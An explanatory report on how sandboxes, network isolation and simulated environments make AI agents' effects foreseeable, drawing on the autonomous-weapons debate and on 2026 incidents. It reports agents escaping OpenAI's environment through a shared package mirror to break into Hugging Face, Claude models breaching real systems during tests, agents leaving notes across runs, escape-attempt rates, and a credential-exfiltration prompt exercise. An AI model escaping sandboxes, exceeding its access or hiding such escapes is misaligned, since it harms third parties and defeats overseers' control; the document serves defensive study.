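# Sandboxes and Simulated Environments as a Way to Make AI Agents' Surroundings Foreseeable

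## Why the surroundings of an autonomous system need to be foreseeable

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its harness is the software around the model that provides its tools, instructions and limits. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems so that the agent can't affect them. An agent with live access can read from or act on real external systems and people. How well anyone can predict an agent's effects depends heavily on whether it runs in a sandbox or has live access. Engineered foreseeability means building an agent's surroundings so that the people responsible can predict what it may encounter and affect.

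Suppose a company wants an agent to clear a backlog of two hundred disputed supplier invoices. The agent has to match each invoice to a purchase order, write to the supplier where the figures differ, and schedule a payment once the two sides agree. Engineers give it a sealed copy of the company's accounting and mail systems, in which simulated suppliers answer its messages and the payment system records transfers without moving money. The finance manager who starts the agent can list every record it could alter and every address it could write to, even though she can't predict which invoice it will open first or how it will phrase a complaint. She also knows that the worst outcome is a ruined copy, which she can delete.

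In the other version, the agent gets the same instructions but works on the real systems, with an open internet connection. Real suppliers reply, some late and some with attachments nobody at the company has seen. A supplier may have changed its bank details last week, or a fraudster may have written to say that it did. The agent may check an address on a web page that the site's owner rewrote that morning. The finance manager knows the agent as well as before and can still describe what usually happens in such jobs. But she can no longer list whom the agent will deal with, and she cannot take back a letter that has arrived or a payment that has cleared.

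The difference matters for responsibility because people usually hold someone answerable for harm she could have foreseen and prevented, and at least partly excuse her for harm she could not. On its own, that rule would reward ignorance, because an operator would have less to answer for the less she knew about where she was sending an agent. One remedy is to let a person start an autonomous system only if she can foresee its effects well enough to judge them. Participants in the debate on autonomous weapons have worked out in some detail what this would require.

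### Foreseeable effects in the debate on autonomous weapons

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone has activated it. The weapon applies force when its sensors detect something in the environment that matches a stored target profile. Existing examples include landmines and air-defence systems that fire on incoming missiles faster than a person could. The user does not choose the particular target or the time and place of the strike, so the effects depend on what the weapon encounters.

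The law of war obliges attackers to limit the effects of their weapons. Boulanin and colleagues argue that attackers can do this only if they can reasonably foresee how a weapon will function in the circumstances and what will result. Even a weapon that follows fixed if-then rules has consequences that are hard to predict, because the same output has different effects in different surroundings. For example, a house may stop being a lawful target when enemy troops leave it, and civilians may approach a target that stood alone an hour earlier. Their overall requirement for human control is that the user have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use, and exercise judgement and intent over the use of force.

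Three kinds of control help meet this requirement. Controls on the weapon's parameters limit the types of target it can attack, where and for how long it operates, and its effects, and they can include a fail-safe that shuts it down outside those limits. Controls on the environment of use keep civilians away, for instance with an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warning signs on land. Human supervision lets a person watch the weapon and veto a strike or switch it off. The experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC convened in 2019 accepted these three controls as a minimum but disagreed about how necessary they would remain. Some expected better technology to reduce the need for them, while others argued that the law requires human judgement however sophisticated the weapon becomes.

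How much the environment can contribute depends on how predictable it is, how well users can observe it during the operation, how far they can control it, and whether an adversary can interfere. Where the environment falls short in these respects, users have to narrow the weapon's parameters or supervise it more closely. Supervision has known weaknesses. The more reliable people believe a machine to be, the less carefully they monitor it, and they struggle to take over in an emergency. After two friendly-fire incidents with the American Patriot air-defence system in 2003, the commander in charge asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An adversary may also jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor.

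Controls on the environment have a mixed record too. Operators of air-defence systems use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships to stay out of the area while the system is active. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. Boulanin and colleagues add that users still have a duty to judge each attack, even when they control the environment.

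The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued with edits in March 2026) starts from the premise that only humans can judge whether an attack is lawful. Once activated, the weapon needs no further human act to strike, so its users must make that judgement when they activate it, without knowing what will trigger a strike, or where or when. They must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that period. The ICRC argues that this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its operating environment, because those constraints limit the number of potential outcomes.

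Two of the ICRC's examples show how much the risk depends on what a weapon might encounter. A weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is relatively unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The larger the area, the longer the operation and the more changeable the situation, the more likely events are to invalidate the users' initial assessment. In the ICRC's view, users who activate a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it are attacking indiscriminately.

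The ICRC campaigns for binding limits on these weapons, and states disagree about how many such limits existing law already contains. The main argument does not depend on that dispute, because anyone who must approve all of a system's possible effects in advance needs them to be few enough to examine. The paper explicitly sets aside how to hold users accountable after harm has occurred, so it supports foreseeability more as a condition for starting a system than as a rule for assigning blame. According to the legal news service Jurist, the 128 states party to the UN convention that hosts the treaty talks failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and left its legal form open.

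### From restricted surroundings to built ones

Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC write about weapons. Applying their reasoning to agents that settle invoices or write code is an explanatory analogy, and the duties of the law of war do not carry over. But like someone who activates an autonomous weapon, the person who starts such an agent does not choose each thing it will act on, and has to decide in advance whether she can accept what it might do. The three controls also have rough counterparts. A harness can restrict an agent's tools, spending and running time, a sandbox restricts its surroundings, and a human reviewer can approve or halt its steps.

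For software, the most important limit of this analogy is that a commander has to work with an environment that already exists. He can pick an empty stretch of sea or declare an exclusion zone around it, but a developer can create a simulated company with forty employees and two hundred invoices, run an agent in it, reset it to its initial state and repeat the job a thousand times. That can shrink the set of possible outcomes much further than an exclusion zone does, and the repeated runs give some idea of how often each outcome occurs. The drawback is that the company is not real. A cleared shipping lane still has real weather and ships in it, whereas a simulated supplier is only as realistic as its builders' understanding of suppliers.

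Two further differences make the developer's task harder than the commander's. First, a mine can do only one thing, while an agent with a command line can write new programs and combine its tools in ways that nobody listed, so fixing its surroundings does not fix what it will do in them. Second, an agent looking for a way to finish its task may test the barriers around it, whether or not anyone meant it to, which a mine does not do. In the SIPRI and ICRC report, an outside opponent makes the environment adversarial, whereas a sandbox may have to withstand the agent inside it.

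A built environment can fix three separate things, and a builder may get one of them right and another wrong.

The first is what exists in it: the files, accounts, machines and records the agent can find, and the people it can write to. In the invoice example, this is the finance manager's list. The list is only as reliable as the builder's knowledge of the contents. Engineers who copy a real mail server also copy its old mail, which may include a working password that everybody has forgotten.

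What an agent can reach from its environment depends on network connections and on credentials, such as passwords and payment keys, that work elsewhere. Containers, virtual machines and network rules are the usual ways to limit this reach. A copy of the accounting system may be accurate in every detail and still have one live connection to the bank. The finance manager can then predict everything the agent will find and still be wrong about the worst that can happen. The forgotten password is also a problem of reach, because it matters only if some route leads to the system it opens.

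The last thing that needs to be foreseeable is how others in the environment respond. A scripted supplier gives the same answer to the same letter every time. A supplier played by another AI model is more lifelike but less predictable, because it may concede a claim in one run and threaten legal action in the next. The finance manager may then know exactly who is in the environment, and that nothing can leave it, but not what replies her agent will get.

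Live access loosens these three to different degrees, so the choice is seldom simply between sealed and open. An agent that can read public web pages but cannot send anything has little power to change the outside world if the restriction works, but its builders no longer control what it finds. If an agent can send mail only to ten named suppliers, the builders know whom it can contact but don't control the replies. The four traits from the weapons debate help compare such arrangements. Builders can record every action and its result in a sealed copy, but on the internet they can often record only what the agent sent, not what the recipient did with it. Strangers on the internet may also have their own reasons to interfere.

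### Three views on how far to rely on built surroundings

Most people who work with agents would use sandboxes at least some of the time, but they disagree about what the default should be and where to focus effort when foreseeability conflicts with usefulness.

One view is that agents should work in sealed environments by default, and that anyone who wants to open a connection should have to justify it. Of the three views, this is the closest to the ICRC's position on weapons, which is to constrain the variables until someone can assess the possible effects, or not to start. Its weak points are practical. The environment has to contain agents that can look for flaws in it, and enough useful work has to be possible inside it. If most of an agent's value comes from dealing with real customers and websites, people will either not use the sealed default or make many exceptions to it.

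Supporters of realism and live access argue that people know little about an agent that has only dealt with simulated suppliers, and that foreseeability inside a copy is of little use if the agent behaves differently outside it. They would accept less certainty about each encounter in return for evidence from real ones, and would rely more on narrow permissions and human monitoring. The strength of their case depends partly on whether results in simulation carry over to real use. It also depends on what passes through a live connection, including hostile material that reaches the agent and mistakes that reach other people.

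The third view relies mainly on the agent itself. Barriers have flaws, and people misconfigure them or wrongly believe they are in place, so an agent must behave well without them. This view somewhat resembles that of the weapons experts who looked to better technology, although a person can hold it and still want to keep every barrier. Good behavior is hard to verify, because testers learn how an agent behaves mostly by watching it in artificial environments, and it may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. It may also mistake real surroundings for a simulation and act as though nothing could hurt the people in them. If that happens because someone wrongly told the agent or the testers that the environment was sealed, there is also the question of who should be held responsible for the harm.

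## How sandboxes and simulated environments are built

A sandbox consists of several layers of software, each of which limits something different. One layer can be strong while another is weak or missing, so two sandboxes may offer very different protection. The sealed version of the invoice job shows how the layers fit together. The agent has to extract the figures from two hundred PDF invoices and compare them with the purchase orders. To do this, it needs to write a short program, install a package that reads PDFs, and run the program. It then has to write to each supplier whose figures differ.

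### One task, layer by layer

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, often on its provider's servers, and produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request, such as one to run a certain command. The harness carries out the request and returns the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a widely used harness called Inspect. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) explains, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, built its own platform on Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the harness as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, and keeps the credentials for calling the model out of the sandbox so the agent can't find and use them.

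With this arrangement, each command in the sandbox starts as a request that the harness can record or refuse. This depends on the tools doing their work in the sandbox. AISI's Inspect manual, *Sandboxing*, warns that creating a container does not move a tool's own code into it. Only the work that the tool requests through a particular interface runs there. Some tools, such as the web search and code execution that model providers offer, run on the providers' own servers. The sandbox's network rules do not cover these, so METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat turning one on as granting network access. If an engineer disconnects the container from the network but leaves the provider's web search on, the environment is still partly open, even though it looks sealed.

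The agent's command runs in a container, a walled-off set of programs and files that shares the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program has to go through it to read a file or open a network connection. Engineers specify a container in advance by choosing an image, which is a package of system files and programs, listing the documents to copy in, and limiting memory and processor use. Inspect creates a fresh container for each test item, even when items share a specification, so that runs don't interfere.

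This specification determines what the environment contains, and most of the finance manager's list of records comes from it. But an image's name can refer to different contents after its publisher updates it, so engineers who want identical runs have to specify the exact version by its digital fingerprint. Ordinary details can also reveal more than intended. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

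A program in a container may gain control of the host and every other container on it by exploiting a flaw in the kernel they share. Engineers can also weaken a container's isolation by giving it special privileges or write access to the host's files. Inspect blocks writable host folders by default, partly because an agent could use one to alter the settings of later runs.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and is usually a stronger barrier than a container. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. gVisor falls between the two, as a program that imitates a kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself. METR offers all three, and its virtual machines are a pared-down kind called microVMs.

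| Barrier | What handles the agent's requests to the operating system | Practical limits on METR's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host machine's own kernel | Few; it can use graphics processors |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program on the host | No graphics processors |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel inside the virtual machine | No graphics processors; fixed memory; most setups cannot run 32-bit programs |

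Engineers often combine these barriers. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, which still confines an agent that escapes the container. MicroVMs are also used in everyday programming. The University of Cambridge's guide for its developers describes a Docker product that runs coding agents in them.

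Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) shows how the choice of sandbox depends on the user. In the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, has to work on the user's own computer, so Anthropic uses restrictions built into the operating system that let the agent write only in its workspace and deny it network access by default. Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge whether a command is safe, so it uses a full virtual machine.

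At first the whole Cowork agent ran inside that virtual machine, and no outside process could exempt a command from the barrier. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the part that calls the model outside and left code execution inside. It judged that this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections the code can use.

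Stronger isolation makes an agent harder to watch. The Cowork virtual machine appears to a company's security software as a single process, and the software cannot inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. In the terms used in the weapons debate, a virtual machine gives its owner more control over the environment but makes it harder to observe, unless the builders add monitoring tools inside.

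The agent can download its PDF package only if the environment's network isolation allows it. Network isolation means technical rules that stop an environment from reaching some or all other machines. Inspect's automatically generated configuration gives a container no network access. A custom configuration replaces that default, and Docker, the container software Inspect uses, then allows outbound internet access unless the new file forbids it. An engineer who writes a custom file only to raise the memory limit can therefore give the agent internet access by accident.

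METR's platform also provides no internet access by default. At its strict level, only the person who launches the evaluation can grant access. If that person has granted none but the task's own files specify internet access, the platform blocks the run from starting, which reveals the mistaken assumption about the network before the agent has done anything. But if that person has listed some allowed sites, their list replaces the task's own without an error message, and a missing site is noticeable only when connections to it fail during the run.

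Many jobs need partial access, so engineers write an allowlist, which names the only destinations or actions an agent is permitted. METR's strict level typically sends such traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program outside the sandbox. The proxy accepts mainly requests that retrieve data from listed sites, so an agent can copy a project from the code-hosting site GitHub but cannot upload one.

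An allowlist lets the finance manager name the sites the agent can contact, but she still has to know everything each site makes possible. Docker's *Policies* cautions that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's gives the agent access to whatever users have posted there. Anthropic used to see its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as a grant of capability, because the agent may be able to use every function the site offers. METR adds that data can still leave inside a permitted request.

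To let agents install the PDF package, engineers can allow access to the public registry where programmers download such software, or they can run a package mirror, an internal store that agents use instead of contacting public registries directly. Docker's "Balanced" policy allows package registries and code-hosting sites by default, while "Locked Down" allows only what the user adds. A web cache can similarly serve stored copies of web pages so that every run sees the same page, but some caches also fetch live pages on request. Mirrors and caches must themselves be secure, because they respond to the agent and may also have their own connection to the internet.

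Several layers keep logs. Inspect records when each command in the sandbox begins and ends, and engineers can search for commands that failed or never finished. Docker's sandbox software and METR's proxy log the hosts that an agent contacts. AISI's Engineering Playbook of June 2026 describes a separate layer between researchers and model providers that lets an organisation audit calls to the models. Logs help people reconstruct a run only if they are complete and somebody reads them. For instance, Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default pass on only the last part of any command output over 10 megabytes and still report success.

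At the end of the run, a scoring program examines what the agent left behind, such as the recorded payments and the letters to suppliers. Inspect then deletes the container and its network, and the next run starts from the original specification. The reset works only if Inspect deletes everything the agent changed. Changes to a shared package mirror remain after the reset, and in May 2026 agents at OpenAI left notes for one another on such a mirror.

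### Tools, host and network as separate choices

AISI's sandboxing guidance divides isolation into three types. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's contact with external systems, including the internet. An arithmetic test may need no tools at all. The invoice agent needs to run code and reach the simulated mail system but nothing beyond it. A hacking test may need many tools and very strong host isolation.

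The toolkit provides different software for different risks. Docker Compose runs several containers together and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers, suits more complex environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI built the toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet, which ruled out many realistic tasks. When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes.

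To know what a sandboxed agent could affect, one needs to know all three settings, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes hacking tests run in virtual machines with internet access deliberately switched on. No agent broke out of its virtual machine, but in 10 of 122 runs agents used the open connection to act against real people and organisations. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access in these tests instead of granting it by default.

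METR's strict level combines several of these controls. It removes special privileges from the containers, uses gVisor or a microVM, and limits the network to what the evaluation's launcher has allowed. If one of these controls is unavailable, the run generally does not start. Evaluators can make exceptions but must record them. For example, a task that needs a graphics processor has to run in an ordinary container, and the evaluator must explicitly accept this first. METR says isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", so for high-risk runs it also recommends that a person approve tool calls.

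AISI intends its guidance to help technical staff and the senior person responsible for the evaluation make decisions case by case. This resembles the ICRC's demand that users of a weapon assess its possible effects before they activate it. The three settings give the responsible person something specific to approve, though she still relies on engineers to confirm that the running system matches the description.

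### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

OpenAI's research environment combined these layers for agents that needed limited contact with the outside. In July 2026, agents used flaws in the design to reach the internet and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described the design in a technical report. OpenAI used the environment to train and evaluate models. One evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

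Each run had its own container. Depending on the task, the agent could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so two agents could have the same tools but different network access. It intended some workloads to run without internet access or tools, while others needed packages or web pages.

Agents installed packages from internal mirrors, including OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, which stores and distributes software. The mirrors let agents avoid contacting public registries and made the supply of packages more reliable. For some workloads, engineers could also add WebCache, which provided internet content under central rules. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with prohibited sites, and to see what its models did on the network. OpenAI says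 the design balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

On paper, an agent with package access and no WebCache could contact the mirror and little else. But the mirror was a complex program that did more than deliver packages, and it could store files that agents wrote to it. Many workloads also used the same Artifactory credentials, so agents in separate containers could interact through one shared service. A list of the container's contents would have shown none of this. To foresee what the agents could affect, OpenAI's engineers would have had to examine everything the mirror could do and connect to.

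OpenAI's new design allows for the possibility that an attacker or agent will take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and the other in the wider computer cluster. It may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a cached web service when a specific job needs it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services it can still contact, and adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The cached web service and the supporting services are still openings, but the new design relies less on any one of them working as intended.

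### Cyber ranges, copied websites and simulated companies

Containers and network rules limit what an agent can reach, but someone still has to build things for it to work on. Tests of hacking ability often use cyber ranges, which are practice networks that resemble real systems. An agent may start on one simulated machine and have to find its way to protected data on another. In a capture-the-flag task, the simplest form of exercise, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target. Scoring is easy because a program only has to check whether the agent submitted the right text. Inspect can create the agent's machine and the target as separate containers and let them communicate over a private network with no outside connection.

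Copied websites apply the same idea to ordinary work. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early set, with 812 tasks on working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, all filled with data from real websites. The agent clicks and types as a visitor would, and for many tasks a program then checks the site for the right result, such as a correct order. The builders know that no stranger will edit a page during a run and that no purchase will reach a real seller. Developers now train as well as test agents on copied sites. OpenAI's report, for example, mentions a training task on a locally hosted social media site.

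*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) places the websites inside a simulated software firm. The firm has internal sites for code, shared documents, project management and chat, and language models play the agent's colleagues. In some of the 175 tasks, the agent must ask a colleague for information that is not in any file. Many tasks have several stages, and the scoring program gives partial credit for the stages the agent completes. Every run starts with the same documents, but the colleagues' answers can vary, as the model-played suppliers' answers can.

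Control evaluations also use a staged workplace, but they test whether the safeguards around an agent would hold if the agent were untrustworthy. Testers give the agent a job there, such as changing a program's code. AISI's Control Arena is a framework for such experiments, and AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also lists Linux Arena, from the research organisation Redwood Research.

### How one simulated customer works

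Many commercial agents talk to customers, and testing them requires simulated counterparties, which are scripted or model-played stand-ins for real people or websites. The best-known origin of this method is tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It covers an online shop and an airline. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction with the customer's goal and constraints, a database, and company policies that the agent must follow. A language model plays the customer based on the instruction, while the agent uses its tools to look up and change records.

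According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the state that the answer key prescribes and its replies contain all the information the customer asked for. A program checks the replies by searching them for particular strings of text. Yao and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9 to the eighth power). Pass^k matters for foreseeability because an operator needs to know how consistently an agent succeeds as well as whether it can.

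In the original tau-bench the customer could only talk. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the customer things to do, because people who call technical support often have to change settings themselves. One of their cases is a phone customer who has no mobile data because airplane mode is on. Its specification has three technical parts:

- A setup function switches airplane mode on in a mock phone, which is a small database of settings and readings.
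- A solution function names the action that fixes the fault, here switching airplane mode off.
- An assertion function states what must be true at the end, namely that the phone's service status is "connected".

The builders may give the simulated customer a persona, either an easy one who is fairly familiar with phones or a hard one who has little technical knowledge. The model that plays the customer also receives written instructions and tools for reading and changing the phone's settings. The agent's tools work on the phone company's records. The agent cannot see the phone, and the customer cannot see the company's records.

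The customer complains that mobile data does not work. The agent can look up the account and then ask whether airplane mode is on. To answer, the customer model calls a tool that reads the mock phone's status. If the agent asks the customer to turn airplane mode off, the customer model calls another tool, which updates the phone's database. At the end, the assertion function checks the service status. The agent passes if the phone is connected, regardless of how well it handled the conversation.

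Barres and colleagues formalise this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several players each see only part of a changing situation. The state *S* contains the company's database, the phone's database and the conversation history. At each turn one player sends a message or uses a tool, and a transition function determines the new state and what a player observes. A reward function *R*: *S* → [0, 1] scores the state. In the phone tasks, the reward depends only on the assertions.

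The method also lets builders produce many tasks from a few parts. Barres and colleagues sorted simple faults into 15 groups and created 2,285 tasks by combining faults, with at most one from each group. They used 114 of these for the main benchmark. A program checked that each combination was solvable and that the problem remained until every step of the solution was complete.

Connecting the simulated customer to a mock phone made its behavior more predictable. The phone gives the model a definite answer to report, so it has less need to make one up. Simulated customers made errors in 16% of the phone conversations, and critical errors in 6%. In the original tau-bench's online shop, where the customer had only written instructions, the figures were 40% and 12%. The lower error rates are evidence that the simulated customers follow their specifications more closely, but not that they behave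 like real callers.

Automatic scoring also works only if the answer key is right. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, an edited set of the airline tasks, keeps only 26 of the original 50. The editors removed tasks with faulty grading or specifications. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Other tasks involved dates that had already passed. In March 2026 Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, which corrects existing tasks and adds tests in which agents have to search large collections of company documents.

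The same release added *τ-Voice*, which uses simulated customers who speak. It tests agents that listen and talk at the same time, so the agent and the customer can interrupt each other. According to Sierra, it reuses 278 existing customer-service tasks, with the same tools and policies, and scores each one by checking the final database. Testers can therefore compare how agents do the same task by voice and by text.

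*T1-Bench* (2026) also uses a model to play the customer. The model writes each message based on a policy for how customers behave, the goal for that turn and the conversation so far. The policy tells it to write briefly, to change preferences or ask for clarification as a person might, and to finish within a limited number of turns. It also rules out requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil. This keeps every task solvable, but it means the benchmark does not test how an agent handles a customer who wants something the company does not offer.

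### Simulated markets and invented tool responses

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market where AI models act as assistant agents that shop for customers and as service agents that sell for businesses such as restaurants. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay inside a closed system. Because the researchers know what each simulated customer wants and what each business sells, they can calculate how good a deal each customer got, which is hard to do in a real market. But one agent's offer changes what the others do next, so even a builder who has specified every participant cannot readily predict how the market as a whole will behave.

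All these environments contain working software, which takes time to build. Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided most of that work in *ToolEmu* (2023) by having a language model invent the tools' responses. If the agent tries to transfer money, the model reads a description of the banking tool and writes a plausible confirmation or error message. Testers can try an agent with dozens of tools that nobody has programmed, including ones that would be dangerous to connect for real.

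Anthropic extended the approach in Petri, which it released in 2025. A tester writes a short description of a situation, an auditor model plays the user and makes up tool results during the conversation, and another model scores the transcript. If the agent has no real tools, its payments and messages cannot reach anyone outside. But the tester has much less control over what the agent encounters, because the auditor may invent a bank balance in one reply and contradict it in a later one. The organisation Meridian maintains a version of Petri for Inspect, and AISI includes it in its current list of extensions.

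## The case for sealed environments by default

Nobody can yet reliably predict what a capable agent will do when its task becomes difficult, so people who favour sealed environments don't want safety to depend on the agent's choices. Some measurements support this premise. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) placed something useful just outside deliberately weakened sandboxes, and recent Claude models tried to get it in a fifth to a third of cases.

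Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. Better training lowers the likelihood, but even a small likelihood adds up over many runs. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a thousand runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For a new model, nobody knows the per-run probability with any confidence. Limiting the damage doesn't require that estimate, because as long as the limit holds, the average harm per run cannot exceed the worst harm the environment permits.

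### From Lampson's confinement problem to present practice

Butler Lampson described a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer running someone else's program, which needs her confidential data, could keep it from passing the data to anyone else. The program could leak the data through files or messages, but it could also hide information in the bill it sent her, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program could observe. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody had meant them to carry information.

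His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. Most useful programs need to call others, so he added a rule of transitivity, under which the customer must also confine any program that the confined program calls and the customer does not trust. In OpenAI's research environment before July 2026, this rule would have required engineers to confine the package mirror as tightly as the containers that used it.

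Lampson worried about data leaks, whereas an agent's operators also worry about what it does to other people's systems. But his rules work the same way whether the program's author was malicious or careless, and they also apply to an agent whose behavior nobody planned.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. They also recommended that systems refuse access unless someone has granted it, and their reason is probably the best short argument for sealing by default. Mistakes are easier to notice under this rule, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and the person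 it blocks complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through without any visible failure.

Some mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

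Both principles are now common policy. An undated OpenAI post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes a network that refuses outbound traffic by default, with a short list of exceptions. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, lists least privilege among the strategies the company embraces. He pairs it with defence in depth, which means that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. Refusing traffic by default did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, however, because engineers can close only the indirect routes they know about.

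### What sealing gives the person responsible

Anthropic sorts the dangers of AI agents into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model and attacks from outside. A sealed environment works against all three, and nobody has to identify which one is happening. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the user had supplied the request. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and outbound traffic could have stopped the transfer.

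Without a boundary, a person or an automated reviewer has to judge each of an agent's actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Its automated reviewer misses about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task. A network rule blocks the same connection every time, however good the agent's reasons sound. The software that enforces the rule can still have flaws. At Anthropic, the established isolation tools held, but a proxy the company wrote itself failed.

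People can also inspect an environment before an agent runs in it. An engineer can try to open a connection from inside the sandbox, list the credentials there and compare both results with the specification. No equivalent test can settle how an agent will behave over the next ten thousand runs. Outsiders have to rely on documentation, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Inspection also finds only the kinds of escape route that the inspector thinks of. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but its agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

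Builders can reset a sealed environment, so they can investigate unexpected behavior by repeating it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rerunning the summer's incidents with particular details of the environment changed, to find out why its models acted as they did. Investigators can't reset a real company's systems to the state they were in on a given afternoon.

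A closed default also makes it clear who set the limits, because someone has to open each connection, and there should be a record of who did so and why. Without that record, two organisations can each assume that the other has restricted network access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online.

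### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents, then resumed them under a set of practices that it also follows internally. In August 2026 it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Anthropic argues that hacking tests need special care because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

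By default, these tests must now run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the interface through which testers call the model. This removes the internet access that agents had used in earlier tests, which the partner had left on by mistake and AISI had allowed deliberately. The keys for calling the model must also stay outside the environment, so that if the sandbox's boundary fails, the agent can't take keys that work elsewhere.

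Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence and had no established process for confirming that a sandbox was sealed. In the four incidents, a misconfiguration gave Claude internet access, although Claude had been told in its prompts that it had none. A simple attempt to reach an outside address before the agent started work would probably have exposed the mistake.

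OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw in the software, which a check of the settings would not reveal. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to let the model look for weaknesses first, by analysing the configuration and then trying to escape. The model would do this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is a sensible use of a capable model, but it makes testers depend partly on the agent's choices again, which sealing is supposed to prevent. If the model finds a way out and does not report it, the testers may conclude that the sandbox is sound.

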